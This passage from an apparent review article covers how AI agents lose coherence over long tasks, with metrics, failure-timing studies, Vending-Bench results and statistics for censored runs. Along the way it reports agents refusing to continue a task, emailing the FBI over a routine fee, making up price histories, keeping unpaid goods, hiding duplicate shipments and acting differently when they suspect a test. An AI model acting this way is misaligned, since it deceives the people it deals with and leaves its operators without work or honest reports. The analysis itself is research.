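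Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than it would if errors were independent, but eight of their ten models show the opposite. They assume that a task in the 30–120 minute band is about four times as long for an agent as a short one, so independent errors would give the short-task success rate raised to the fourth power. For Qwen3 30B that is 0.758⁴, or 33.0%, and its actual success rate was lower, at 22.2%. Mistral 24B, one of the eight that did better than predicted, succeeded on 62.6% of these tasks, compared with a prediction of 29.5%. Most of the data therefore suggest a falling hazard, as seen across METR's tasks.

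Partial credit, which the researchers call the *graceful degradation score*, divides a task into three to six subtasks and adds up the weights of those the agent completed:

partial credit = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₘsₘ

Each *s* is 1 if the agent completed that subtask and 0 if it didn't, and the weights add up to 1. In one task, the agent has to fix a web application that sends the database a separate query for every order. Finding the cause is worth 0.25, reducing the number of queries 0.35, preserving the data 0.20 and passing the tests 0.20. An agent that finds the cause and reduces the queries but corrupts the data and fails the tests gets 0.60.

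| Average partial credit | Up to 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | 2 hours or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 0.90 | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.44 |
| Web research | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Document processing | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.71 |

Scores on software tasks fell by half, while scores on document tasks hardly changed. The researchers explain that a document task that takes a person 45–60 minutes may need only 4–8 tool calls, compared with 15–25 for a software task that takes a person the same time. The time a person takes is therefore a poor guide to how much an agent has to keep track of in document work.

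Partial credit distinguishes an agent that nearly finishes from one that barely starts, which helps when pass@1 is close to zero. It doesn't show when progress stopped or whether the unfinished work is useful. A refund agent that finds the order, checks the policy and then pays the wrong person could still get most of the credit.

The researchers also used partial credit to test whether memory helps. In the second harness, agents could save notes, which the harness added to their instructions at every turn. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, no model improved. The researchers classify six models as worse off and four as unchanged. Kimi K2.5's score fell the most, from 0.85 to 0.71. They think the notes used up steps and context that the agents needed for the task. The harness also capped each run's input at 120,000 tokens and added the notes to the ordinary history rather than replacing it.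 The experiment is evidence against adding notes to a history that already fits in the context window, but it provides little evidence about notes that replace a history too long to fit.

### A variance ratio that follows the success rate

The *variance amplification factor* compares how much success varies on long and short tasks:

variance of pass@1 across long tasks / variance of pass@1 across short tasks

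For the published results, Khanal and colleagues pooled the two longer bands into one group and the two shorter bands into another. The four strongest models had ratios of 2.37 to 2.60, and the other six had ratios of 0.26 to 1.26. The researchers had expected a high ratio to indicate instability, but concluded that it indicates capability, because strong models sometimes succeed on long tasks while weak ones consistently fail.

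The variance in this formula is between tasks, however, not between runs. A model that always solved the same 83% of long tasks and always failed the rest would have a high ratio even though its runs never differed. The ratio also adds almost nothing to the success rates. If a model either always or never solved each task, the variance would be p(1 − p), where *p* is its average success rate. That formula comes close to the published ratios:

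| Model | Success on shorter tasks | Success on longer tasks | Ratio from p(1 − p) | Published ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.3% | 83.2% | 2.24 | 2.49 |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 90.7% | 72.7% | 2.35 | 2.37 |
| Qwen3 32B | 72.7% | 48.8% | 1.26 | 1.26 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.2% | 4.9% | 0.31 | 0.26 |

Llama 3.1 8B has a low ratio because it fails nearly every long task, so its results on those tasks vary little. The researchers advise choosing models with both a high success rate on long tasks and a high ratio, but favouring a high ratio would penalise models for getting better at long tasks. If DeepSeek V3 became as good at the longer tasks as it is at the shorter ones, its ratio would fall to about 1.

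### Detecting a meltdown from recent tool calls

The *meltdown onset point* is the only one of the four measures that gives a date. Khanal and colleagues describe a meltdown as a change from coherent work, even if mistaken, to behaviour such as looping, self-contradiction or inventing tool results. They try to detect it from the entropy of the agent's last five tool calls:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of the five calls that used tool *i*. The entropy H is zero if all five calls used the same tool, and it rises as the calls are spread more evenly across tools. The alarm goes off at the first step where H is above 1.711 bits and higher than it was five steps earlier.

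Suppose an agent lists a folder, reads a file, edits it, runs the tests and reads the file again. Reading makes up 0.4 of the calls, and the other three tools 0.2 each. Reading contributes 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.529 bits and each of the others 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.464, for a total entropy of 1.92 bits. That is above the threshold, so this ordinary debugging would set off the alarm if the previous five calls had been less varied.

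| Last five calls | Entropy in bits | Above 1.711? |
|---|---|---|
| One tool five times | 0 | No |
| Two tools, used 3 and 2 times | 0.97 | No |
| Three tools, used 2, 2 and 1 times | 1.52 | No |
| Four tools, one of them twice | 1.92 | Yes |
| Five different tools | 2.32 | Yes |

With a window of five, the rule in effect triggers when an agent uses at least four different tools. An agent stuck on one tool has an entropy of zero and never triggers it, although looping is the first symptom the researchers describe. Their harness also stops a run if the agent makes the same call with the same arguments three times within six steps, but an agent that keeps searching for the same thing in slightly different words would trigger neither check.

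The alarm went off in 19% of DeepSeek V3's runs on the longest tasks and 13% of MiniMax M2.5's, but almost never for the weaker models. Khanal and colleagues call this a paradox, because these two models also earned the most partial credit on those tasks. They suggest that strong models try more ambitious strategies and sometimes end up calling the same tool repeatedly with small variations. But repeating one tool would lower the entropy, so it can't have set off the alarm. A simpler explanation is that these two models switch between tools more often. Kimi K2.5 succeeded about as often as these two on the longest tasks, yet the alarm went off in only 4% of its runs.

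Nobody has shown that the alarm detects meltdowns. The researchers took its thresholds from 1,590 runs on short tasks, and they have left the table for its accuracy blank until they have a set of hand-labelled meltdowns. Until then, the 19% is best read as the share of runs in which an agent's tool use became varied.

### Early mistakes and late signs

Zhao and colleagues collected 1,184 failed runs by seven models in three harnesses on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and had people examine the trajectories. The median failed run had 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7, lock-in at about step 12, and the first visible sign at about step 16.

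The time available for a rescue varied widely. In 39% of the runs, the decisive error and lock-in came at the same step, but 239 runs remained recoverable for more than ten steps after the error. Lock-in describes what the agent actually did, so recovery may still have been possible after that point. After Git's error message at step 23, GPT-5 could perhaps have moved its pages into the repository, and the run would then have had no lock-in at step 6.

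Wang, Wen and colleagues, who described the Alex Turner run, also found that errors start early. In 95 failed runs by systems of several cooperating agents, the earliest fault that led to the failure came a median of 18% of the way through the run. In 68 of the runs, evidence contradicting the mistake appeared before the end, but the agents acted on it in only seven. Even when an agent or tool detected a problem, no response fully removed it. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the loop returned in another form.

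Agents can make mistakes and still succeed, so the first mistake doesn't necessarily mark where an agent loses track. Zhao and colleagues found at least one error in 71% of successful runs, so a rule that dated the loss of coherence to the first error would misclassify most of them. Visible signs of error were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%), but agents responded to at least one such sign in 92% of the successful runs and only 37% of the failed ones before lock-in.

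Sometimes the agent isn't responsible for how a run ends. One of the collections that Wang, Wen and colleagues used has 58 runs by a hand-built system. In 26 of them, the model provider's content filter stopped the coordinating agent, and in 25 of those the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The people who labeled the collection blamed one of the other agents for 21 of those 25 failures.

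### Different ways of losing coherence

Some agents do the right thing and then undo it. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, compared trajectories on coding benchmarks with the reference patch, which is the fix that the project's developers actually made. Columbia University hosts a short description of the work, DAPLab's *Coherence Collapse*, which distinguishes failing to find the relevant code from failing to keep a solution coherent after finding it. In one harness, 914 failed runs on SWE-Bench-Verified had edited the right functions but still produced a wrong patch. Kim and colleagues classified 39.7% of these as coherence collapse, in two forms:

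- In *confused thrashing* (29.1%), the agent edits the right file at least three times, but none of those edits remains in the final patch.
- In *near-correct corrupted* runs (10.6%), the agent makes an edit that shares more than half its tokens with the reference patch, then overwrites or damages it.

In the second form, the loss happens when the agent overwrites its good edit, so it can be dated precisely. In five of the 914 runs, the agent wrote exactly the reference patch and later overwrote it. Kim and colleagues submitted those earlier versions to the benchmark's tests, and all five passed. A harness that saved every version that passed the project's tests might have let these few runs succeed. Most of the other "near-correct" edits matched the reference patch only partly.

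Coherence collapse made up 21.7% of these failures in the shortest quarter of runs and 63.7% in the longest quarter. Thrashing accounts for nearly all of the increase, and a longer run gives an agent more chances to make the three edits that the definition requires. The destruction of nearly correct work was unrelated to run length, which suggests that long contexts aren't its main cause. Neither form of collapse can be used to raise an alarm during a live run, because both definitions require a reference patch.

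In *Strained Coherence*, Pandya, Zhang and Lyu (2026) look for points where an agent explicitly acknowledges a conflict in writing and then acts without resolving it. In one task, an agent had to work out from data which variables influence which, knowing that nothing influences variable U. Its software returned two arrows pointing into U. The agent noted that this contradicted the constraint, then reversed both arrows without asking why the data had produced them, and the run failed.

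A language model searched 44 runs by a Qwen model for this pattern. Of the 16 runs it flagged, 15 failed (94%), compared with 13 of the other 28 (46%). A program that only counted words such as "but", "wait" and "contradicts" did almost as well: 14 of the 16 runs it ranked highest failed. On 43 runs by a Gemma model, 75% of the flagged runs and 55% of the others failed, a difference that could easily be chance. Thirteen of the Gemma runs contained no written reasoning to search.

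*The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) presents HORIZON, a benchmark that sorts agents' failures into seven categories. Four also occur in short tasks: misreading the environment, misunderstanding instructions, making false assumptions and planning badly. The other three occur mainly in long tasks: ignoring a constraint that is still in the context, building on an earlier mistake, and losing information that no longer fits in the context. For example, a shopping agent filters for new products, then adds a refurbished one to the cart after viewing many pages. The categories help a developer decide what to fix, but each label applies to a whole run and doesn't show when the agent went wrong.

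The benchmark lengthens tasks by inserting necessary steps or by combining several independent tasks. Across more than 3,100 trajectories in web, operating-system, database and simulated robot tasks, success fell gradually at first and then sharply as tasks got longer. Some decline would occur in the combined tasks even if the agent never lost track, because it has to succeed at every component task.

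### Would another reader choose the same step?

Researchers need human labels to check a rule for identifying when an agent loses track, and the people applying the rule should agree. Researchers usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that occur by chance. When a second author labelled 100 of the coding failures, the labels matched in 90% of cases across three broad classes. About 50% would have matched by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50), or 0.80.

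Two experts who sorted 40 failed runs into HORIZON's categories agreed with a kappa of only 0.61. The full collection was labelled by a language model, whose labels matched one expert's more closely (0.84) than the two experts' labels matched each other. This suggests that the model applies the categories as that expert does, but it doesn't show that either applies them correctly. Forty runs are also too few to test seven categories well.

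Two people labelled every failed run in *Failure as a Process*, both starting from a draft by Claude Opus 4.6. Their agreement on the timing of the three points was at least 0.94, using a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. They may have agreed partly because they had read the same draft, and labelling a sample without it would test this.

Wang, Wen and colleagues used Claude for all their annotations and do not report how well it agrees with human annotators using the same rule. They compared 88 of the runs with existing human labels for the "decisive" step. Claude's step was within one step of the human label in 59% of these runs, and in 45% of those from the hand-built system, which were longer. Claude chose an earlier step than the human label in 37 runs and a later one in 11. Many of its choices were earlier because the definitions differ. Claude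 was looking for the step where the error entered, while the human labels mark the step whose correction would have prevented the failure.

Even perfect agreement wouldn't prove that the chosen step caused the failure. A more direct test is to restart the agent several times from different points in the run. If eight of ten restarts from just after step 5 succeed but only one of ten from just after step 6 does, then step 6 caused the failure. Pandya and colleagues cite earlier work that uses replays to locate failures, but none of the dating rules described here has passed such a test. Resubmitting the five destroyed patches comes closest, since it proves that a correct solution existed at the point in question.

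### False alarms and late warnings

Researchers who develop a rule from failed runs alone can't tell how often it would flag a successful run. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied only failed runs, and Kim and colleagues applied their categories only to failures. An agent that discards three attempted fixes before finding a fourth that works looks like a thrashing agent until near the end.

Pandya and colleagues list behaviour that their detector should ignore: admitting uncertainty and choosing the best available option, trying a truly different approach, or gathering more information. These rules didn't always work. Three of the 12 Gemma runs that the detector flagged succeeded, and in each the agent had expressed a doubt and then resolved it.

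Zhao and colleagues tested a live monitor on both kinds of run. The monitor was a language model that read only the beginning of a trajectory and judged whether the run had already passed lock-in. When it flagged a run, it was right 82% of the time, but it caught only 18.2% of the cases past lock-in when given just the task's name and 28.8% when also given the requirements. It raised false alarms on 2–3% of the early portions of successful runs.

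That test used equal numbers of failed and successful runs, which makes the alarms look more reliable than they would be for an agent that rarely fails. Suppose 50 of 1,000 runs fail, and the monitor checks each run once. If it catches 28.8% of the failures and raises a false alarm on 2.5% of the successes, it will produce about 14 correct alarms and 24 false ones. Checking repeatedly during each run would produce more of both.

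The warnings also came late. The monitor's median lead time before lock-in was zero, and it flagged fewer than 9% of failures in advance. In *Strained Coherence*, the first flag in failed runs came at a median of 84% of the way through for Qwen, with nine steps left, and 83% for Gemma, with five left. That detector read the whole trajectory before placing its flags, so a live version might do worse.

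Some monitors appear to give earlier warnings because they detect hard tasks. Researchers often score a monitor by its AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one, where 0.5 is chance. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues built a predictor that uses only how often the same model failed the same task before. It scored 0.945 across all tasks, but exactly 0.5 when they compared successes and failures at the same task. Early monitors that used data from the current run scored only 0.50–0.55 on that stricter comparison.

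A test can also accidentally reveal information about the rest of the run. Setting a checkpoint 25% of the way through requires knowing the run's total length, which is often related to failure. One monitor scored 0.63 at such a checkpoint but 0.57 at a fixed step where it had read a similar amount. A fair test therefore sets checkpoints by step number. The figures of 18% and 84% above can describe finished runs, but an agent's supervisor can't act on them during a run.

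Across 17 models, failures were harder to predict for stronger agents. The same-task score was 0.83 for the weakest model but below 0.5 for the two strongest. In simulations with one of the coding models, stopping doubtful runs early solved more tasks for the same number of tokens only once the monitor's score reached about 0.84 to 0.93. That threshold applies to saving computation, but a retailer could use a much weaker signal to pause a refund agent before it makes a payment, because checking a false alarm would take someone only a few minutes.

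## Measuring progress in runs with no finish line

Finding the step where a run went wrong requires knowing that the run failed, but some work never reaches a point where a grader could decide that. A shop, for example, has to find stock, serve customers and pay its bills every day. To test an agent on such work, researchers let it run for a long time and track its progress. They have to choose how to measure progress and how to count runs that hit a limit while the agent is still on course.

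### A vending machine and $500

The best-known test of this kind is *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), from the founders of Andon Labs, a company that has AI agents run businesses to see what goes wrong. Each agent starts with a simulated vending machine and $500, and pays a fee of $2 a day. It finds wholesalers with a search engine and orders from them by email. A language model writes the wholesalers' replies, using facts about the real companies. A second agent fills the machine, sets the prices and collects the cash in place of a person. A formula calculates each day's sales from the prices, the range of products, the weather and the day of the week.

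Backlund and Petersson made each of these jobs easy so that a decline in performance over time would point to a loss of coherence rather than to hard problems.

The score is the agent's net worth at the end: its cash, the money still in the machine, and the unsold stock at its wholesale price. A run stops after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took 5–10 hours of real time and about 25 million tokens.

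That token count makes the runs sound longer than they are. At each step, the harness sent the model at most the last 30,000 tokens of the history, so the total mostly counts the same text repeatedly. A thousand steps at 30,000 tokens each would total 30 million. To remember anything from before the last 30,000 tokens, the agent had to save a note and look it up later.

### An order that hadn't arrived

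One run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke down within about 18 simulated days. The agent wrongly assumed that stock it had ordered had already arrived, which is how breakdowns in these tests usually started. The wholesaler's email gives a delivery date, the agent tells its helper to fill the machine that morning, and the helper reports an error because the goods come later in the day. The agent could solve the problem by checking again in the afternoon.

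Instead, the agent searched for emergency contacts and emailed an executive team that didn't exist. It also got a rule wrong, assuming that the business would fail after ten days without sales. At message 245 it announced that the business was closing. The simulation has no way to close the business, so the $2 fee continued. At message 311 the agent reported the fee as an unauthorised charge, and at message 359 it wrote to the FBI about a "cyber financial crime". By message 391 it was refusing to continue, and it kept refusing for the remaining messages, almost two-thirds of the run, which ended at message 1,076.

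The score hardly reflects this. Sonnet's worst result was $476 with nothing sold, probably from this run, since the agent quoted the same balance in one of its refusals. Simulated time moves only when the agent uses a tool, so an agent that stops acting also stops paying the fee. GPT-4o's agents, on average, sold 258 items and ended with only $335.

Other runs broke down differently. In o3-mini's worst run, the agent began typing the names of its tools as ordinary text instead of calling them, and nothing happened for about 1,300 messages. In another run, Gemini 2.0 Flash declared at message 245 that its business had failed, and it did nothing useful for hundreds of messages. Around message 1,081, it noticed the date on an old email, had the machine filled and made some sales. A rule that marked the end of coherence at the first long idle stretch would have placed it too early in this run.

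### Five runs of the same model

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. They also had one person play for five hours through a chat interface:

| | Average net worth | Lowest net worth | Days until sales stopped | Share of the run until sales stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 82% |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 80% |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 | 100% |
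| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 13% |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50% |

Sonnet earned far more than o3-mini on average, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, while o3-mini did so in four. Someone who could run several businesses and keep the best would choose Sonnet, but someone with only one might prefer o3-mini. Backlund and Petersson expect human results to vary much less, because the person they tested thought bankruptcy was very unlikely even over many attempts. That is a reasonable guess, but they have only one human run to support it.

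They also asked whether agents broke down because their context had filled. Sonnet's 30,000-token context was full after 51 days on average, but its sales continued for another 51 days. Across the nine models, the correlation between the day the context filled and the day sales stopped was only 0.167. GPT-4o mini did worse with a 60,000-token context than with a 10,000-token one.

This is good evidence that a growing context doesn't explain everything, but the correlation itself is very weak evidence. It is based on only nine averages, not individual runs, so its 95% interval is wide, from about −0.56 to 0.75. For three of the nine models, sales stopped within a week after the memory filled. A breakdown long after that point could also have happened because old messages were dropping out of the context and the agent had lost something it needed. To test that, researchers would have to check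 in each run whether the agent's first serious mistake involved a fact that was no longer in its context.

All of these models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores and breakdowns say little about current agents.

### Scores in 2026

Andon Labs has since replaced the test. In Vending-Bench 2, the agent runs the machine for a full simulated year, and its score is the money in its account at the end. As Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes it, the new version adds dishonest suppliers, late or failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The following scores come from the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* and from a September post, Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026):

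| Model | Average final balance | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 ± 1,074 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 ± 2,094 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | $10,937 ± 1,181 | 5 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | 6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $9,619 ± 1,338 | 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | 6 |

The best models can now run a business for a year and make money, which none of the 2025 models could do reliably. GPT-6 Astra earned about a quarter of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a strong human strategy would earn.

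GPT-6 Astra's lead over Claude Opus 5 may not be secure. If the ± figures are standard deviations of the five runs, the gap is about four times its standard error, but if they are standard errors, the gap is less than twice its standard error and chance could explain it. Oddly, Claude Opus 5.5 earned less than Opus 5 despite being newer, and Opus 4.7 earned almost as much as Opus 5.

### Coherence or business skill?

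Claude Opus 4.8 produced the strangest result in the series. In the model's system card, Anthropic reports a final balance of $2,992 at maximum reasoning effort, down from $10,937 for Opus 4.7. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) recalled that the team at first suspected a fault in the benchmark.

Anthropic had trained Opus 4.7 in business skills and dealing with hostile agents, but left this training out for Opus 4.8 because it had contributed to dishonest behaviour. The new model was more honest, easier to cheat and worse at negotiating. It wasn't a worse agent in general. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and research tasks, it did slightly better than Opus 4.7 in single runs (59.9% against 59.3%), although the share of tasks solved in all three runs was lower (48.1% against 52.8%). Those tasks take about 20 turns each, so they don't measure how well the model keeps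 to a plan for a simulated year.

The details in Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) point to two kinds of weakness. Opus 4.8 failed at business skill when it sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, including more than $9,000 for a "membership" in one run, and accepted prices about twice as high. Other behavior looks more like a loss of coherence. The model left its machine mostly empty for long periods, rewrote the same strategy document about 100 times per run, and accumulated a dozen overlapping notes with names such as "biz_state" and "BUSINESS_STATE".

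Reasoning effort complicates the comparison further:

| Reasoning effort | Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.8 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | $7,971 | $5,787 | −27% |
| Maximum | $10,937 | $2,992 | −73% |

We would expect the missing business training alone to cause a similar loss at both settings. Andon Labs suspects the harness, which compacts (summarises) older history whenever the context fills up. At maximum effort, Opus 4.8 wrote about five times as many reasoning tokens as at high effort, which led to more than twice as many compactions, and each one can lose details. Claude Fable 5 also did better at high effort than at maximum, according to a correction in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for that model. The harness explanation is plausible but untested. Andon Labs could test it by checking whether the balance recovers when Opus 4.8 has a larger context at maximum effort.

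Deception can also raise profit. In the September tests, Opus 5.5 made up price histories when bargaining with suppliers, GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Grok 4.7 followed a written policy of hiding duplicate shipments. An agent that follows a dishonest policy for months is coherent in the sense used here, and the score rewards both its coherence and its dishonesty.

An agent can also earn little because it suspects that it is being tested. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a November article in the Chinese outlet 新智元, summarises a post by Andon Labs about Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models. According to the article, the agent recalled details of the simulation from the published Vending-Bench paper and treated a supplier's bankruptcy as a trap and customers' complaints as exam questions. It placed only small orders, which don't qualify for wholesale prices,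 and came 12th. The agent pursued its goal too cautiously, but nothing in the account suggests that it lost track of that goal.

A large final balance is therefore fairly good evidence of coherence, because an agent that forgets its orders or leaves its machine empty can't earn much over a year. A small balance is only weak evidence against coherence, because poor bargaining also lowers profit. The balance over time is more informative than its final value, since poor bargaining lowers profit from the first week, whereas a loss of coherence should appear as a change within the run. For example, an agent that earns $20 a day all year ends with $7,800, while one that earns $40 a day for 182 days, then stops ordering and only pays a $2 daily fee, ends with $7,414. Their final balances are similar, although only the second agent lost track of its task.

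### Real shops happen only once

Agents may behave differently if they suspect they are in a simulation, and one way to avoid this is to have them run real businesses. In Project Vend, Anthropic has a Claude agent run small shops for its staff. Anthropic reports that loss-making weeks had largely disappeared by the later part of the project. But its staff also kept changing the harness, for instance by adding customer-tracking software, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from better models.

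Andon Labs has the same difficulty with a café in Stockholm. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro managed it first and lost about $6,000, not counting fixed costs. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then took over and seemed to do better. But newspaper coverage had brought unusual demand while Gemini was in charge, and business was quieter by the time GPT-5.5 started. There is only one café, so Andon Labs can't repeat those months with the other model.

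Petersson describes a way around this, in which Andon Labs copies the agent's real history up to some moment, clones the business as it stood then, and lets the agent continue in a simulation. He reports that an agent with months of real emails in its history is much less likely to suspect a test, at least for the first few turns. Andon Labs used the method to replay a real incident in which a Gemini agent running a radio station played a Nazi marching song at a listener's request. In 25 replays per model, Grok 4.3 played the song more than 90% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash about half the time, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did.

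The same method could be used to measure coherence. A tester could start 25 copies of a shop from week 2 and another 25 from week 20, let each run for one simulated week, and count how many in each group stay on course. That would show whether a long history makes an agent more likely to lose track, without requiring 25 complete runs.

### Runs that a limit cuts short

Counting how many runs stay on course is hard because some runs stop before anyone can see how they would have ended. Statisticians call these runs censored. Suppose a tester plans ten runs of eight hours each. Three agents go off course, at hours 1, 3 and 6. Two more are still on course when they hit a token limit, at hours 2 and 4. The other five are still on course at hour 8.

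The estimated share of runs that would stay on course for eight hours depends on how the tester treats the two censored runs. It is 70% if the tester counts them as successes, 50% if the tester counts them as failures, and 62.5%, or five out of eight, if the tester leaves them out. None of these methods uses the fact that one censored run lasted at least two hours and the other at least four.

The *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, a standard tool in medical trials, uses that information. Each time a run loses track, the tester multiplies the estimate by the share of the runs still being observed that stayed on course. A censored run counts for as long as it lasted and then drops out:

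| Hour | What happens | Runs observed until then | Multiply by | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One loses track | 10 | 9/10 | 90% |
| 2 | One hits the limit | 9 | | 90% |
| 3 | One loses track | 8 | 7/8 | 79% |
| 4 | One hits the limit | 7 | | 79% |
| 6 | One loses track | 6 | 5/6 | 66% |
| 8 | Five are still on course | 5 | | 66% |

The result is 66%, but with so few runs, a standard 95% interval extends from about 26% to 88%. The estimate never falls to 50%, so the tester can't give a median and can only say that it is probably beyond eight hours.

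The method assumes that a censored run had the same prospects as the runs that continued. In effect, it gives the run that stopped at hour 2 a 73% chance of reaching hour 8 (7/8 × 5/6) and the run that stopped at hour 4 an 83% chance (5/6). Adding these chances to the five runs that reached hour 8 gives 6.56 out of 10.

Token limits can easily break this assumption. An agent that starts to struggle often retries commands, rereads files and writes long explanations of what went wrong, so it uses up its tokens sooner than an agent making progress. The limit then ends runs shortly before they would have failed. If the two censored runs had only a 30% chance each, the expected share would be 56%, and the Kaplan–Meier estimate would be 10 points too high.

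A limit can also have the opposite effect. In the first Vending-Bench, the 2,000-message limit tended to stop busy agents after fewer simulated days because they used more messages each day, while idle agents could skip through the calendar. The human player is the clearest example. The table above gives 67 days until sales stopped, fewer than for Claude 3.5 Sonnet or o3-mini, but the person was still selling when the five hours ended, so the real figure is more than 67.

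The best remedy is to let the censored runs continue with more tokens. If that costs too much, the tester can compare how quickly each run used tokens before it stopped, and read the end of each censored trajectory for signs of trouble. The tester should also report the 50% and 70% figures, because the true share for these ten runs must lie between them, however the limit affected them.

These measurements depend on a clear rule for when an agent has lost track. Ending a run at the first long idle stretch would count the Gemini agent that recovered as a failure. Allowing time for recovery would count it as a success, but the tester would have to observe each run for longer. Either rule works if the tester chooses it before seeing the results.

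### Projects that last for days

The longest pieces of work by agents happen outside benchmarks. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, July 2026) describes how Claude helped move Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had about 535,000 lines of Zig, and the work took 11 days with one engineer supervising. GitHub rebuilt the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about three and a half months. One engineer did most of this with support from a team, according to *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (November 2026) in the newsletter Engineer's Codex. The engineer put the AI bill at about $120,000 and thought the job would once have taken a whole team a year or two.

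These projects show that agents can contribute to very large pieces of work under supervision, but not that an agent stayed coherent for 11 days, let alone three and a half months. Those figures are the time from start to finish, which can include any number of separate runs, restarts and corrections. A rewrite also suits agents unusually well, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do and a team can translate many of its files separately. And people are more likely to publish a rewrite that worked than one they abandoned.

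Developers' statements about hours of work have the same problem. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) says that Claude Mythos Preview needed 60 hours to find an attack on a proposed standard for digital signatures, but the model was working with a researcher. In October 2026, CNN described another Anthropic project in which about 950 Claude agents searched DNA databases for 21 hours. That comes to nearly 20,000 agent-hours, but no agent had to keep track of anything for longer than 21 hours, and most may have worked on much shorter tasks.

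Such figures would be far more useful with a record of the interventions, because the total time doesn't show how long the agent worked unaided. Suppose a project takes 20 hours, and an engineer has to put the agent back on course at hours 3 and 9. The agent worked unaided for three stretches, of 3, 6 and 11 hours. The first two ended in failure, and the third is censored because the work finished before the agent failed again. A tester could use stretches like these from many projects to make a Kaplan–Meier estimate of how long the agent stays on course, though stretches from the same project aren't independent.

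### What the harness adds

Even without human help, a good harness can make a project succeed when the model alone would nearly always fail. Suppose a project has ten stages and an agent has an 80% chance of completing each one. If it works straight through and any mistake ruins the project, it succeeds 0.8¹⁰ of the time, or about 11%. Now let the harness run tests after every stage and restart the stage if they fail, for up to three attempts:

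| Checks after each stage | Chance that a stage ends correctly | Chance that the project succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 11% |
| Tests that catch half of all failures | 88.8% | 30% |
| Tests that catch every failure | 99.2% | 92% |

The model is the same in all three rows. The calculation assumes that attempts are independent and that a restart undoes the damage. If the tests miss half of the failures, most projects still fail, and a third attempt adds almost nothing.

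Notes are less certain to help. In the first Vending-Bench, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a long summary every day and never reread one. Opus 4.8's many overlapping notes may have been worse than a single good one. In the memory experiment described earlier, Khanal and colleagues found no benefit from adding notes to the existing history.

*Engram*, a system from MIT, uses notes differently. Karimi, Noorbakhsh and colleagues (2026) built it for research on computer systems, where an agent may have to test dozens of ideas before one works. In *Improving Coherence and Persistence in Agentic AI for System Optimization*, they argue that a single agent gets worse as its context fills up, while several independent agents keep rediscovering the same things.

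Engram therefore uses a sequence of agents. Each one starts with an empty context and reads the task and a short *Research Digest* written by the agents before it. It forms a hypothesis, writes code, runs an experiment and studies the results, repeating this until it decides to stop. It then adds a summary to the digest with its best score, what it learned, what didn't work and what to try next. All its code and logs go into an *Archive*. The digest and archive are files outside the context, so they take up space in it only when an agent opens them.

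One test problem was to copy data from one place to many others across several cloud providers as cheaply as possible within a time limit. Sending the data through intermediate stops can be cheaper, but with 71 locations there are far too many possible plans to check. Karimi and colleagues ran each system ten times, with 100 experiments per run. With OpenAI's o3 model, Engram's best plan in each run cost $662 on average, less than those of the four other AI systems tested. One of these was Glia, whose agents use the same cycle of hypothesis and experiment but share nothing with one another, so the comparison suggests that the handoff itself helps.

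Engram's best plan cost $622, slightly less than the best human design at $626. Like pass@k, this counts only the best of many results, which is fair here because a user can check the cost of every plan and keep the cheapest. The average run produced a plan that cost about 6% more than the human design.

The systems did best when the instructions suggested the general strategy of treating the problem as mathematical optimisation and then simplifying it. Adding the full mathematical formulation brought no measurable further gain. Without the hint, Engram still found designs based on optimisation, but Glia and the other systems stayed with simpler methods. Human advice at the start can therefore account for some of the success that a reader might credit to the agent's persistence.

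Engram lets a project run longer without making any one agent stay coherent for longer, since each agent only has to stay on course until its own handoff. That distinction hardly matters to someone who wants a cheaper way to move data. It matters more in work that has no equivalent of Engram's simulator, which measures success after each attempt. In such work, a wrong conclusion in the digest could mislead every later agent, and an agent starting with a fresh context would find the error harder to notice because it hasn't seen the evidence behind the conclusion.

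### What to report about a long run

Anyone who publishes a result from a long run, whether a benchmark score or a finished project, should give readers enough to separate the model from its help. That means stating:

- how many runs they started, how each one ended, and how they chose the run they describe, with failed and abandoned runs included
- the rule for deciding that an agent had lost track, whether they set it in advance, and whether an agent could recover
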